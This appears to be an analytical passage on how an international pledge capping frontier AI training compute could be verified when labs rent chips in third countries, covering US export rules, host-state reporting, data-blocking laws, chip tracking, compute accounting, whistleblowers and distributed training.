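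Host states have a different grievance. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers now needs a license for advanced chips, while an American competitor in the same industrial park does not. Washington can reply that large numbers of chips have passed through the region and that some may have gone missing, as in the Megaspeed case. This justifies closer checks on shipments, but it doesn't show that American ownership makes a data center safe, since an American-owned site could also have a tenant with a hidden owner. Detecting that owner would depend on how carefully the supplier prepares its reports.

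Some critics call the policy inconsistent because the United States has agreed to license sales of the H200, an H100 with more memory, to China while restricting the rental of similar chips in nearby countries. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the H200 policy creates ambiguity, is hard to enforce and gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have. A defender could answer that sales licenses let Washington set the number and type of chips, whereas the rental market had no limit. But the conditions on sales to China rely on Chinese buyers to keep out unauthorized remote users, and American officials would have trouble checking that they do.

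The broader bill has critics too. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that restricting remote access would probably slow foreign adversaries' military and AI development, but warns that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would also limit innovation in the United States. The extent of that limit depends on how the dispute over cloud services is resolved, since a rule for every foreign user of hosted software would affect far more American businesses than the few affected by a rule for customers who rent thousands of chips.

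The way Washington made the rule may also weaken it. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen this happen with one of the Bureau's rules. The Bureau must apply definitions that others drafted, including the linking rule. It gave the public no chance to comment beforehand, but comments are open until 19 January 2027, so companies and foreign governments can still press for changes.

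### What a treaty could copy, and what it could not

The rule's threshold has an advantage over a limit in FLOP because R knows on the day S signs how much capacity S can use, while the number of operations becomes known only as the run proceeds. A treaty could use both, with the limit of 10^26 FLOP defining a breach and a limit in TPP determining which leases an entrant has to declare. Even if leases just above 12,000,000 TPP took up all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, there would be about 26,000 leases, which an international office could handle.

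An entrant's declaration should count each user's total, so L would have to declare 43 small clusters even if nobody had linked them. The operators wouldn't need to discover the connection, because the duty would rest on E and L, who know about it.

The clause on later changes of use is worth copying unchanged. For existing leases, a treaty should ban frontier training from the first day and allow the 90 days only for paperwork. It should leave out the exemption for recommender systems, or at least require L to declare the chips and let inspectors test the claim. The duty has to apply to users from every member, including the most powerful one, not only those from embargoed countries.

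States without a chip industry could not easily copy the American penalty. Indosat in Indonesia and Datasection in Japan have reason to obey an American rule because they will want more American-designed chips. If E, or a project of ten states without a chip industry, ordered R to report its customers, R could ignore the order and lose nothing. A project that included the United States could make reporting a condition of every large chip sale, which would give operators in non-member countries a reason to cooperate.

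Control of the supply has limits even if the United States takes part. It is weak over chips that operators already own, and weaker still over Chinese-made chips. It also depends on one government maintaining its policy, and Washington never enforced the Diffusion Rule and suspended the affiliates rule after about six weeks. The treaty would have to oblige the supplier to keep the condition in place until the members agreed to drop it. If the United States were the entrant, control of the supply would not restrain its labs, so the other members would need a pledge from Washington that covered chips at home and a way to verify it.

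## What can host countries be asked to do?

H's police can walk into the data center where L is training its model, read the meters and cut the power. No other state can do any of this without H's consent. But H has made no pledge, and it earns money from tenants like S. It earns little from a single run. If a third of S's $87 million rent is profit for R and H taxes profits at 20%, H collects less than $6 million. H has more reason to worry that other customers will leave if it becomes known for reporting its customers. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

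### Flags of convenience

Shipping has a similar problem. A Greek or Japanese shipowner can register a vessel in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, and the vessel sails mainly under that country's law. Critics call these registrations flags of convenience. The three countries register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but doesn't define one. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, the convention's tribunal held that a weak link doesn't entitle other states to treat a registration as invalid.

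Like Panama, H earns money from foreigners who prefer its rules. But while a ship may never visit its flag state, the data center depends on H's land and electricity, so H can't claim that the run is out of its reach. The building can't be moved to another country, though S can copy a partly trained model abroad within hours.

The comparison also fails because L's run is harder to stop than an unsafe ship. Ships have to call at ports, and since 1982 European port authorities have jointly inspected foreign ships, detained dangerous ones and published each flag state's record. A training run never has to pass through another country, and the finished model leaves H over a cable. The closest equivalent to a port call is the operator's next order of chips.

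In the chip trade, Singapore is more like a flag state. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most of the rest went straight to other countries. A project should therefore ask for records from both the country where the buyer is billed and the country where the chips are located.

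### Malaysia: a permit for leaving, not for renting

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for all shipments of American AI chips out of or through the country (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The legal basis is a narrower catch-all clause, which requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse an item that isn't on Malaysia's control list. MITI, the trade ministry, said the measure was meant to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list.

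Even if H had copied the permit, it wouldn't affect L's run, because the chips stay in H. Only the model leaves H, and the announcement doesn't mention models.

The US rule of November 2026 hurt Malaysia's data center industry even before Washington announced it on 16 November. On 13 November, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centers had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). On 18 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. The government would notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government also wanted to know what the rule meant for data center services to third parties, which is the part that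 matters for rented compute.

Two weeks later Johari asked the United States for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips into Malaysia. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. So a host can have full legal power over its data centers and still not know who owns the chips in them, let alone who rents them. The most useful thing to ask of such a country is a register of large clusters and their customers. H could make registration a condition of the building permit or the grid connection, which every large data center needs.

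On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as accepting that American companies may have to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but refusing similar terms for investors from China or elsewhere. He was talking about chip production, so his answer doesn't settle whether Malaysia would help restrict renting, but it suggests that Malaysia would resist a rule that singled out tenants from one country. A duty to report every large customer, whatever its nationality, would be easier for Malaysia to accept.

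### Singapore: punishing lies told to suppliers

Singapore has gone further in the courts. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip, it charged three men with fraud over the purchase of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. It charged four companies in July 2026, when police also seized or froze about S$56 million in assets, most of it a bungalow. The main accusation, according to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026), is that executives of the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. By 13 November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The newest defendant, a director of another firm, faces 41 charges over 917 servers. If each server held eight H100s, that would be about 7,300 chips, more than a fifth of what L needs.

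These are charges under Singapore's own fraud law, so prosecutors don't have to prove a breach of American export rules. H could use the same approach against S if S lied to R about who would use the chips. It wouldn't work if R knew about L, because S wouldn't have deceived anyone.

Checks on customers are less strict. A Singapore Customs advisory from April 2025 encourages traders and their agents to screen customers and end users (Chambers, *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies*). It offers advice about shipments and places no duty on companies that rent out computing power.

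Singapore's response to the November rule was friendlier than Malaysia's. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government could facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore but does not enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore had already allowed the check at Megaspeed in June 2025. According to Tham, after its own investigation it gave Alice Huang a stern warning for knowingly giving police inaccurate information and barred her from returning. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, praised the cooperation and said Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" (AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026)). The two governments are still working out arrangements for continued access to American technology.

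There is some resentment too. Young (2026), in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, found that the exemption for American companies could put Singapore's own operators at a disadvantage, although operators expected limited disruption.

### The Gulf: chips in return for conditions

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed American licenses for advanced chips since 2023, so Washington could offer licenses in exchange for commitments. In May 2025 the UAE agreed to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. American companies were to operate data centers on a new campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to invest in data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI in November 2025. The White House said it gives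 the kingdom American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence.

That same month the US Commerce Department let G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. That many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days, on the assumptions used for the Asian leases.

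These deals are the best evidence that a host will accept foreign conditions on its territory in exchange for enough chips. But the conditions serve American security, and the public summaries mention no limit on training. They would not stop L from renting in Abu Dhabi if E were on good terms with Washington. The November rule's license requirement for five named countries does not cover either Gulf state, but its rule on Chinese customers applies to data centers there as it does elsewhere.

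### Laws that forbid a provider to report

Even a willing operator may break the law by telling a foreign government about a customer. Suppose H is France and the operator wants to send four pieces of information to E and the project: S's name, the name of S's director, the internet addresses from which L's engineers log in, and the number of chips.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about identifiable people, which includes the director's name and probably the engineers' addresses, but not S's name or the number of chips. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data has force only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The regulation also allows transfers on other grounds, such as an important public interest, but EU or national law has to recognize that interest, and E's promise to ten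 other states doesn't qualify by itself. Without an agreement, the operator might be able to send only the part of the report that doesn't identify anyone.

A French law of 1968 complicates the other half. Article 1 *bis* forbids anyone to request or pass on economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign court or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty or French law allows it. The penalty is up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. The number of chips is technical information. A routine report, sent before anyone suspects L, arguably isn't evidence for a proceeding. But the operator's information matters more once the members open a case against E, and its answers to their follow-up questions would then be evidence.

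Laws that restrict giving information to foreign authorities, called *blocking statutes*, don't bind foreign courts. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that the French statute did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce documents. A provider with business in both countries may have to choose which law to break. China's Data Security Law is stricter, since it bars organizations in China from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

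A lease clause that allows reporting can waive S's own right to confidentiality, but it can't override a public prohibition like the French one. A treaty with H would remedy that. Under the treaty, H's own law would require the operator to report to H's authorities, who would pass the information on, so the operator would never have to answer a foreign state.

### A government's own workloads

If the tenant is E's intelligence service, H may face a different obstacle in *state immunity*, which protects a state from the courts of other states. Most countries make an exception for commercial dealings, so R could sue the agency for unpaid rent. But property that a state uses for public, noncommercial purposes has much stronger protection. In 2012 the International Court of Justice found that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing a legal charge on Villa Vigoni, a German-owned cultural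 center. If E's agency owned chips in H and used them for military research, H's courts generally couldn't seize them.

Immunity protects the agency less if R owns the chips. H can inspect R as it would any other local business and order it to end the job. Taking a copy of the agency's model is riskier. In December 2013 Australian agents seized documents from the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep them sealed until it had decided the case, which the two countries later dropped. E's claim would be weaker than Timor-Leste's because a model isn't legal advice, but H's government would probably still hesitate to copy it.

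Embassies have more protection than either. Under the Vienna Convention of 1961, the host's officials may not enter without permission, and the mission's archives are inviolable wherever they are. An ordinary embassy has no room for a run that draws 35 megawatts, but a *data embassy*, a foreign state's data center or server room with similar protection, could be made large enough.

Estonia set up the first data embassy in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. It keeps copies of important state registers there so the government can keep working if an attack disables its systems at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search the premises without Estonia's consent. This restriction makes sense for backups, which take little computing power and don't need to be inspected by anyone else.

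Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a much broader proposal in April 2025, the draft Global AI Hub Law. It describes three arrangements:

- a foreign government has a data center for its own use, under its own law and with immunities agreed between the two states;
- an operator runs a data center in which a foreign state's law applies by agreement with that state;
- a provider stores customers' data under the law of a foreign country that Saudi Arabia has designated.

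The draft is meant to attract customers who want chips and cheap power in the kingdom without putting their data under Saudi law. The first arrangement is the most dangerous for a pledge. Under it, E's defense ministry could install 32,500 H100s in H, and H could promise not to enter the site. H's officials would still see the shipments arrive and how much power the site drew, but they couldn't check what the chips were computing. Under the third arrangement, private labs could pose part of the same problem if H needed help from E's courts to see the data of a customer like S.

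States can give up immunity by treaty, so the pledge should require E to waive it for the project's inspectors at any site with more than a set amount of AI computing capacity. When H negotiates a data embassy, it can also protect itself by limiting the inviolable area to storage and ordinary servers. Estonia's backups would fit easily within such a limit. If E insists on secrecy for a large cluster, the members can treat that as a reason to withhold shared chips, whatever the cluster is doing.

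### A bargain modeled on bank reporting

Tax authorities used to have the same difficulty with foreign banks. In 2010 the United States passed a law requiring banks abroad to report accounts held by Americans, and imposed a 30% withholding tax on certain American payments to banks that refused. The OECD turned the idea into a shared system, the Common Reporting Standard, in 2014, and countries began exchanging data under it in 2017. A bank asks where its customer is resident for tax, identifies the people who control passive companies that hold accounts, and reports the balance and income to its own government. That government sends the information to the customer's home country every year without waiting for a request. In 2023 the system covered 134 million accounts worth almost €12 trillion.

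A proposed version for compute would work as follows for S in H.

| Who reports | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | R | The actual user, S's parent and beneficial owners, and the country from which staff direct the job | Before signing |
| R | H's authority | S's answers, the number and type of chips, the site, the dates and the price | Within days of signing |
| Operator | H's authority | R's name, the chips in use and the chip-hours so far | Monthly |
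| H's authority | E, the country where S is registered, and the project's office | The combined file | At signing, then monthly |
| E | The project's office | Whether L had declared the lease, and what E has done about it | Within 30 days |

Only H's authority receives both R's contract and the operator's usage record, so it can check one against the other. If S falsely names itself as the user, L's name won't be in the file, but E could still compare the file with L's payroll and bank records.

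Two features of the tax system would have to change. It is slow, because a country has until the end of September to send the previous year's data. If L trained from January to March 2027, E might hear about it as late as September 2028, 18 months after the run had ended. The system also relies on the home country wanting the information. A tax office wants it because it can collect money, but E may not, so the project's office gets its own copy.

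H would want limits on how others use the data. Tax treaties restrict the use of exchanged information, and they let a country with poor safeguards send data without receiving any. H could insist on the same terms and withhold code, training data and anything else that would reveal trade secrets.

In return, H could get reliable access to chips and the customer records that Malaysia lacks. If the project included a state that could withhold new chips, a host that refused would lose access to them. A project without such a member has a weaker tool, which is to forbid its own companies to rent large clusters in countries that don't report. Even if L ignored the ban, H would lose the rent from L's law-abiding competitors.

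### Did automatic reporting work for taxes?

Earlier tax treaties required countries to share information only on request. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that these treaties mostly led people to move deposits to havens that had signed fewer of them. A request is of little use to a government that doesn't already suspect someone. Singapore's offer to facilitate checks when Washington has concerns has the same weakness.

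Automatic exchange worked better. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that households held offshore wealth worth about 10% of world GDP both before and after automatic exchange began, but that the share escaping tax fell from around nine-tenths in 2013 to about a quarter in 2022. These estimates are rough because they depend on assumptions about hidden wealth, but they suggest that reporting can change behavior without driving all the business away, which should reassure host countries.

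Some of the money moved to where it would not be reported. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage (2020) found that the new standard reduced foreigners' deposits in tax havens by 11.5%, while deposits rose in the United States, which has never joined the standard. A reporting system for compute would have an even larger gap without the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country had about three-quarters of the computing capacity in its database of AI supercomputers.

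Other money moved into assets that the standard didn't cover. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimate that about a quarter of what left the havens in response went into property, much of it in Britain. L's equivalent would be to have S buy chips instead of renting them. H's register should therefore list every large cluster, including those with no customer to report.

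## Could other parties detect a breach on rented capacity?

Inspectors could search every building L owns in E and find none of the chips used for the run in H. The data center in H is no secret, since H approved its construction and the chip seller knows what it delivered there. But outsiders don't know that S's lease is really L's. The members therefore have to connect a known cluster to an undeclared user, rather than find a hidden site.

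Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers or scattered stocks of chips as a separate task from accounting for the use of known data centers. Even a complete account of one site in H might not show whether E has breached its pledge, because labs from states that never made a pledge may train there too. An unexplained run is a breach by E only if it is L's.

### One run among 20 million chips

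L's 32,500 H100s are 0.16% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. A run ten times larger, 10^27 FLOP in the same 90 days, would take 325,000 H100s, or 1.6% of that total. Both shares shrink as more chips are delivered. If the world's stock has doubled since the end of 2025, L's share is 0.08%.

Comparing totals works no better for worldwide sales than for rental abroad. To notice L, the members would need to know the gap between chips sold and use declared to within 0.16% of the total, and public estimates are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own chips, called TPUs, at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range is 1.4 million wide, which equals 43 runs of L's size or four of the larger ones.

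The errors are this large because outsiders have to infer sales from other figures. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue and average chip prices. It then divides the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates and company statements, such as Nvidia's remark that large cloud providers account for "approximately 50%" of data center revenue. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, so assigning one percentage point of all its sales to the wrong buyers would misplace more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, three times what L needs. Epoch AI also has no full breakdown of the smaller owners, and R would probably be one of them.

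Sellers could count chips much more precisely from their own delivery records. But even a perfect count wouldn't expose L, because R's chips would be included and would be where they should be.

Looking at individual leases is more useful. The stock at the end of 2025 had room for only about 600 leases as large as L's, so an office with a list of them could ask who was behind each one.

### Place, workload or user

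Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart add detail on chip tracking and inspections. The table sorts these methods, along with provider logs and payments, by what they could reveal about L's run.

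| Method | Identifies | Whose consent it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Place and owner | Sellers and owners, unless the law compels them | Sellers have the data; a shared register would be new |
| Location check | Place, roughly | Chip owner and chip maker | In early use |
| Signed usage record | Workload | Operator and chip maker | Research |
| Provider logs | Account name and rough workload | Operator, and sometimes H | Works today |
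| Inspection | Place and number of chips | H and the operator | Works today |
| Power and network data | Rough workload | Operator or electricity company | Meters exist; reliable analysis is research |
| Payments | Who pays | Banks and the states that regulate them | Works today, if banks or their states cooperate |
| Staff interviews | User and workload | E for L's staff, H for R's | Works today; success rate unknown |
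| Whistleblowers | User and workload | No state's, though E could punish them | Works today; success rate unknown |
| National intelligence | Any of the three | Nobody's | Works today, but hard to prove to others |

Baker and colleagues think each of their layers, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. That is more plausible when two states check each other's data centers, because a state is usually responsible for a forbidden run in its own data center. In a third country, a technical method could show that a forbidden run took place without showing whose it was. Contracts, payments and people are more likely to reveal that it was L's.

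### Chip registers and location checks

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and a developer can link several sites into one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international register of chip factories, the relevant chips and the data centers holding them. The members would then know that R's site had enough chips for a frontier run and was worth asking about.

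A location check tests whether registered chips are still in place. In the most promising version, trusted servers send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers from the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is cheap for a treaty, and it could be lower because a demonstration on H100s used existing cloud servers.

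Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that only physical inspections and timed replies met all their criteria, which included accuracy and security. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

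CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports. Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract the secret key that its signature depends on. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

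Adoption has begun anyway. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies like R to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It covers over 100,000 chips so far. Even if all were B200s, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 1% of the stock at the end of 2025. According to Voltgrid News, only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can produce the signed reports, so R's H100s couldn't.

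The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks for advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

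None of this would catch L, because R's chips never leave H and every check would confirm that. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection using the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking chips is not feasible at scale. Nvidia's plans make that claim look too pessimistic, but a chip's location still doesn't show who is using it.

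Nvidia's reported demand for customer lists would be more useful here. Before allocating chips, the company now asks these cloud firms who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. R's list would include S. A project could compare such lists with its members' declarations if Nvidia agreed to share them or a government ordered it to.

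### Usage records and the hours left over

To learn what R's chips compute, the members need records that neither R nor S can rewrite. One proposal is for each chip to log and sign traces of its own activity. Another, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds a secure processor that can save snapshots of the chip's memory and report whether they match the declared job. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many such technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

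The members would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample at the factory, perhaps one in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If someone had tampered with the 32,500 that L needs, it would almost certainly include one. But factory tests can't detect tampering after delivery, so inspectors would also need seals or spot checks in H.

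Reliable records would allow what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the operator lists every job with the chips and hours it used. Verifiers rerun parts of some jobs in a data center that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then subtract the computing time of the confirmed jobs from the site's total capacity and check whether enough is left for a forbidden run.

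Suppose R's site has 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days it can supply 216 million chip-hours, and L's run needs about 70 million. If verifiers can explain 95% of the total, the unexplained 10.8 million chip-hours are about 15% of what L needs, too few for the run. The accounting can therefore tolerate a fairly large error at one site, although a much smaller error would ruin a comparison of worldwide totals.

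A dishonest operator could still list a real job and exaggerate the time it took. To catch this, verifiers have to know how many chip-hours the job should need, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Rerunning part of a job requires the customer's code and data, which a commercial customer would share only under strong guarantees of secrecy.

A signed record could help identify the user if it included a digital fingerprint of the finished model. If inspectors later found a model with the same fingerprint at L's offices, the match would link L to the record. But any further training changes the fingerprint, so the lack of a match would not clear L.

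### Inspections, power and network limits

Physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to check that none left the building. They would need permission from H and the operator, but not from E or L. They would still need R's contracts to learn who had rented the chips.

A cloud provider can see power and network data, which can suggest that a tenant is training a model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders could rely on such data against a state that was trying to hide a training run, though temporary access to the code would help outsiders calibrate their tests.

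They are more optimistic about limiting what the chips can do. For example, an operator could wire chips together in groups of 128 and give each group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that training normally exchanges. If S claimed to run a chatbot, R could offer it 254 of these groups. S would have little reason to refuse unless it wanted to train. The test needs R's cooperation but no access to S's code. It is weaker against newer training methods, which exchange much less data.

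### Money and people

L's payments to S leave records at both companies' banks, and $87 million is a large sum for a company with no visible product. E can order its banks to hand over L's records. If E is protecting L, the members have to ask the state where S keeps its account. That state may agree to help under existing treaties.

Staff can most directly connect the chips to L. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to implement, but they can't say how well the programs would work. If 40 people know whose run it is and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 55%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 87%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because L would choose people it trusted and all of them might fear the same police.

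Renting gives the members an advantage over an inspection of L's own data center, because R's salespeople and the operator's technicians don't work for L and live outside E's reach. They may know only S's name, or they may have met the engineers. The project could pay witnesses rewards and help them move to another member state.

Interviews need more cooperation. E would have to let inspectors question L's staff, and H would have to let them question R's. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. That would put pressure on E, but not on H or R if H had never joined the agreement.

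National intelligence agencies can search for violations without anyone's permission, and Aarne and Petrie expect them to do so and to report violations to an international body. An agency that intercepted a message naming L as S's client might still be unwilling to show it to the other members, because that could reveal its source. The tip would be more useful for choosing which lease to inspect than for proving a breach.

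### Training spread over distant sites

Ordinary training keeps thousands of chips in constant contact. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. In theory, this needs less than 100 megabits a second between sites, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The usual connections inside a data center carry at least 400 gigabits a second, thousands of times more.

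*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for a run across several clusters and "decentralised" for one on chips that a community contributes. L would be interested in distributed training. Published distributed runs are getting larger but are still far below the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The largest published run of this type by May 2026, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of the limit in E's pledge. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections wasted little of their time.

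Rahman used published experiments to estimate what larger runs would require, and concluded that developers could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute using sites too small for any proposed register. At 10^26 FLOP, however, the hardware would cost about $3.8 billion, more than 40 times the price of L's lease, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures are uncertain because the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies.

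L could use a few large rented clusters, which would waste less of the computation than thousands of tiny sites. Rahman cites a 2025 study that found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centers over 4,800 kilometers of cable. Large clusters are therefore the more realistic threat to a pledge on rented capacity.

Spreading a run across sites makes compute accounting much weaker. If verifiers leave 5% of the time unexplained at each of seven sites with 100,000 H100s, the gaps add up to about 76 million chip-hours, enough for L's whole run. Each lease may also fall below a reporting threshold. More host states have to agree to inspections, and the rest of the run may continue if one operator stops its part. Limits on network speed also lose much of their value. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, large runs could become physically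 undetectable within a decade.

But spreading out a run takes more chips for the same result, and every extra lease adds a contract, payments and people who know about it. Rahman expects chip tracking, whistleblowers and traditional intelligence and police work to remain among the most effective countermeasures, and thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably be ineffective. Kryś and colleagues also think export controls will remain relevant. This is a reason to spend more on registers and witnesses than on analyzing network signals when checking a pledge.

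### A run split between two countries

Suppose H has joined the proposed reporting system and another country, N, has not joined any agreement. L rents 16,250 H100s in H through S and the same number in N through a second company, T. Each half performs 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the distance between the sites reduces efficiency by 10%, the run takes 100 days instead. S has told R that it runs a chatbot for businesses.

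| Record | What it shows | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| R's contract, filed with H | S rents the chips for its own chatbot | Steady use day and night, with few outside users |
| Operator's log-in records | Staff direct the job from E | S's statement about who uses the chips |
| L's bank records | About $43.5 million each to S and T | E's declaration, which lists no leases for L abroad |
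| L's payroll | L pays engineers who work on S's job | S's claim to be independent |
| Seller's delivery records | At least 16,250 H100s are in N | Nothing, because N reports no users |

H's authority can find the conflict over S's chatbot without help. The log-in records then point to E. If the members can get the bank and payroll records, those point to L.

The file from H covers only half the computation. Since the pledge should count a model's total compute, the members need evidence from N to prove that L passed 10^26 FLOP. But the undeclared lease is itself a breach, which would be enough for them to demand the training records and have the operator pause the job in H.

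Those records could expose the other half. If the two sites regularly combine their changes to the model, the copy in H contains the results of work in N. Verifiers could rerun a stretch of the training that included one of these exchanges, using only the data logged in H. Their result would differ from the model L had saved, which would show that something outside H had changed L's model, but not where the outside chips were. This test requires L's code and data and a trusted place to rerun them.

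If nobody in N reports, the members have only the seller's delivery records, L's payments to T, and whatever staff or intelligence agencies reveal. Satellites can show that N has a data center, which everyone already knows. The seller can threaten to withhold N's next chips.

Detection is much harder if H doesn't report either and E is protecting L. The members then have no lease, no usage record and no access to L's staff. They might notice that L has released a model too capable for the chips it declared, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic has trained some frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. They could question E and withhold shared chips on suspicion. To prove the breach, they would probably need someone at L, S or R to give them the contract.
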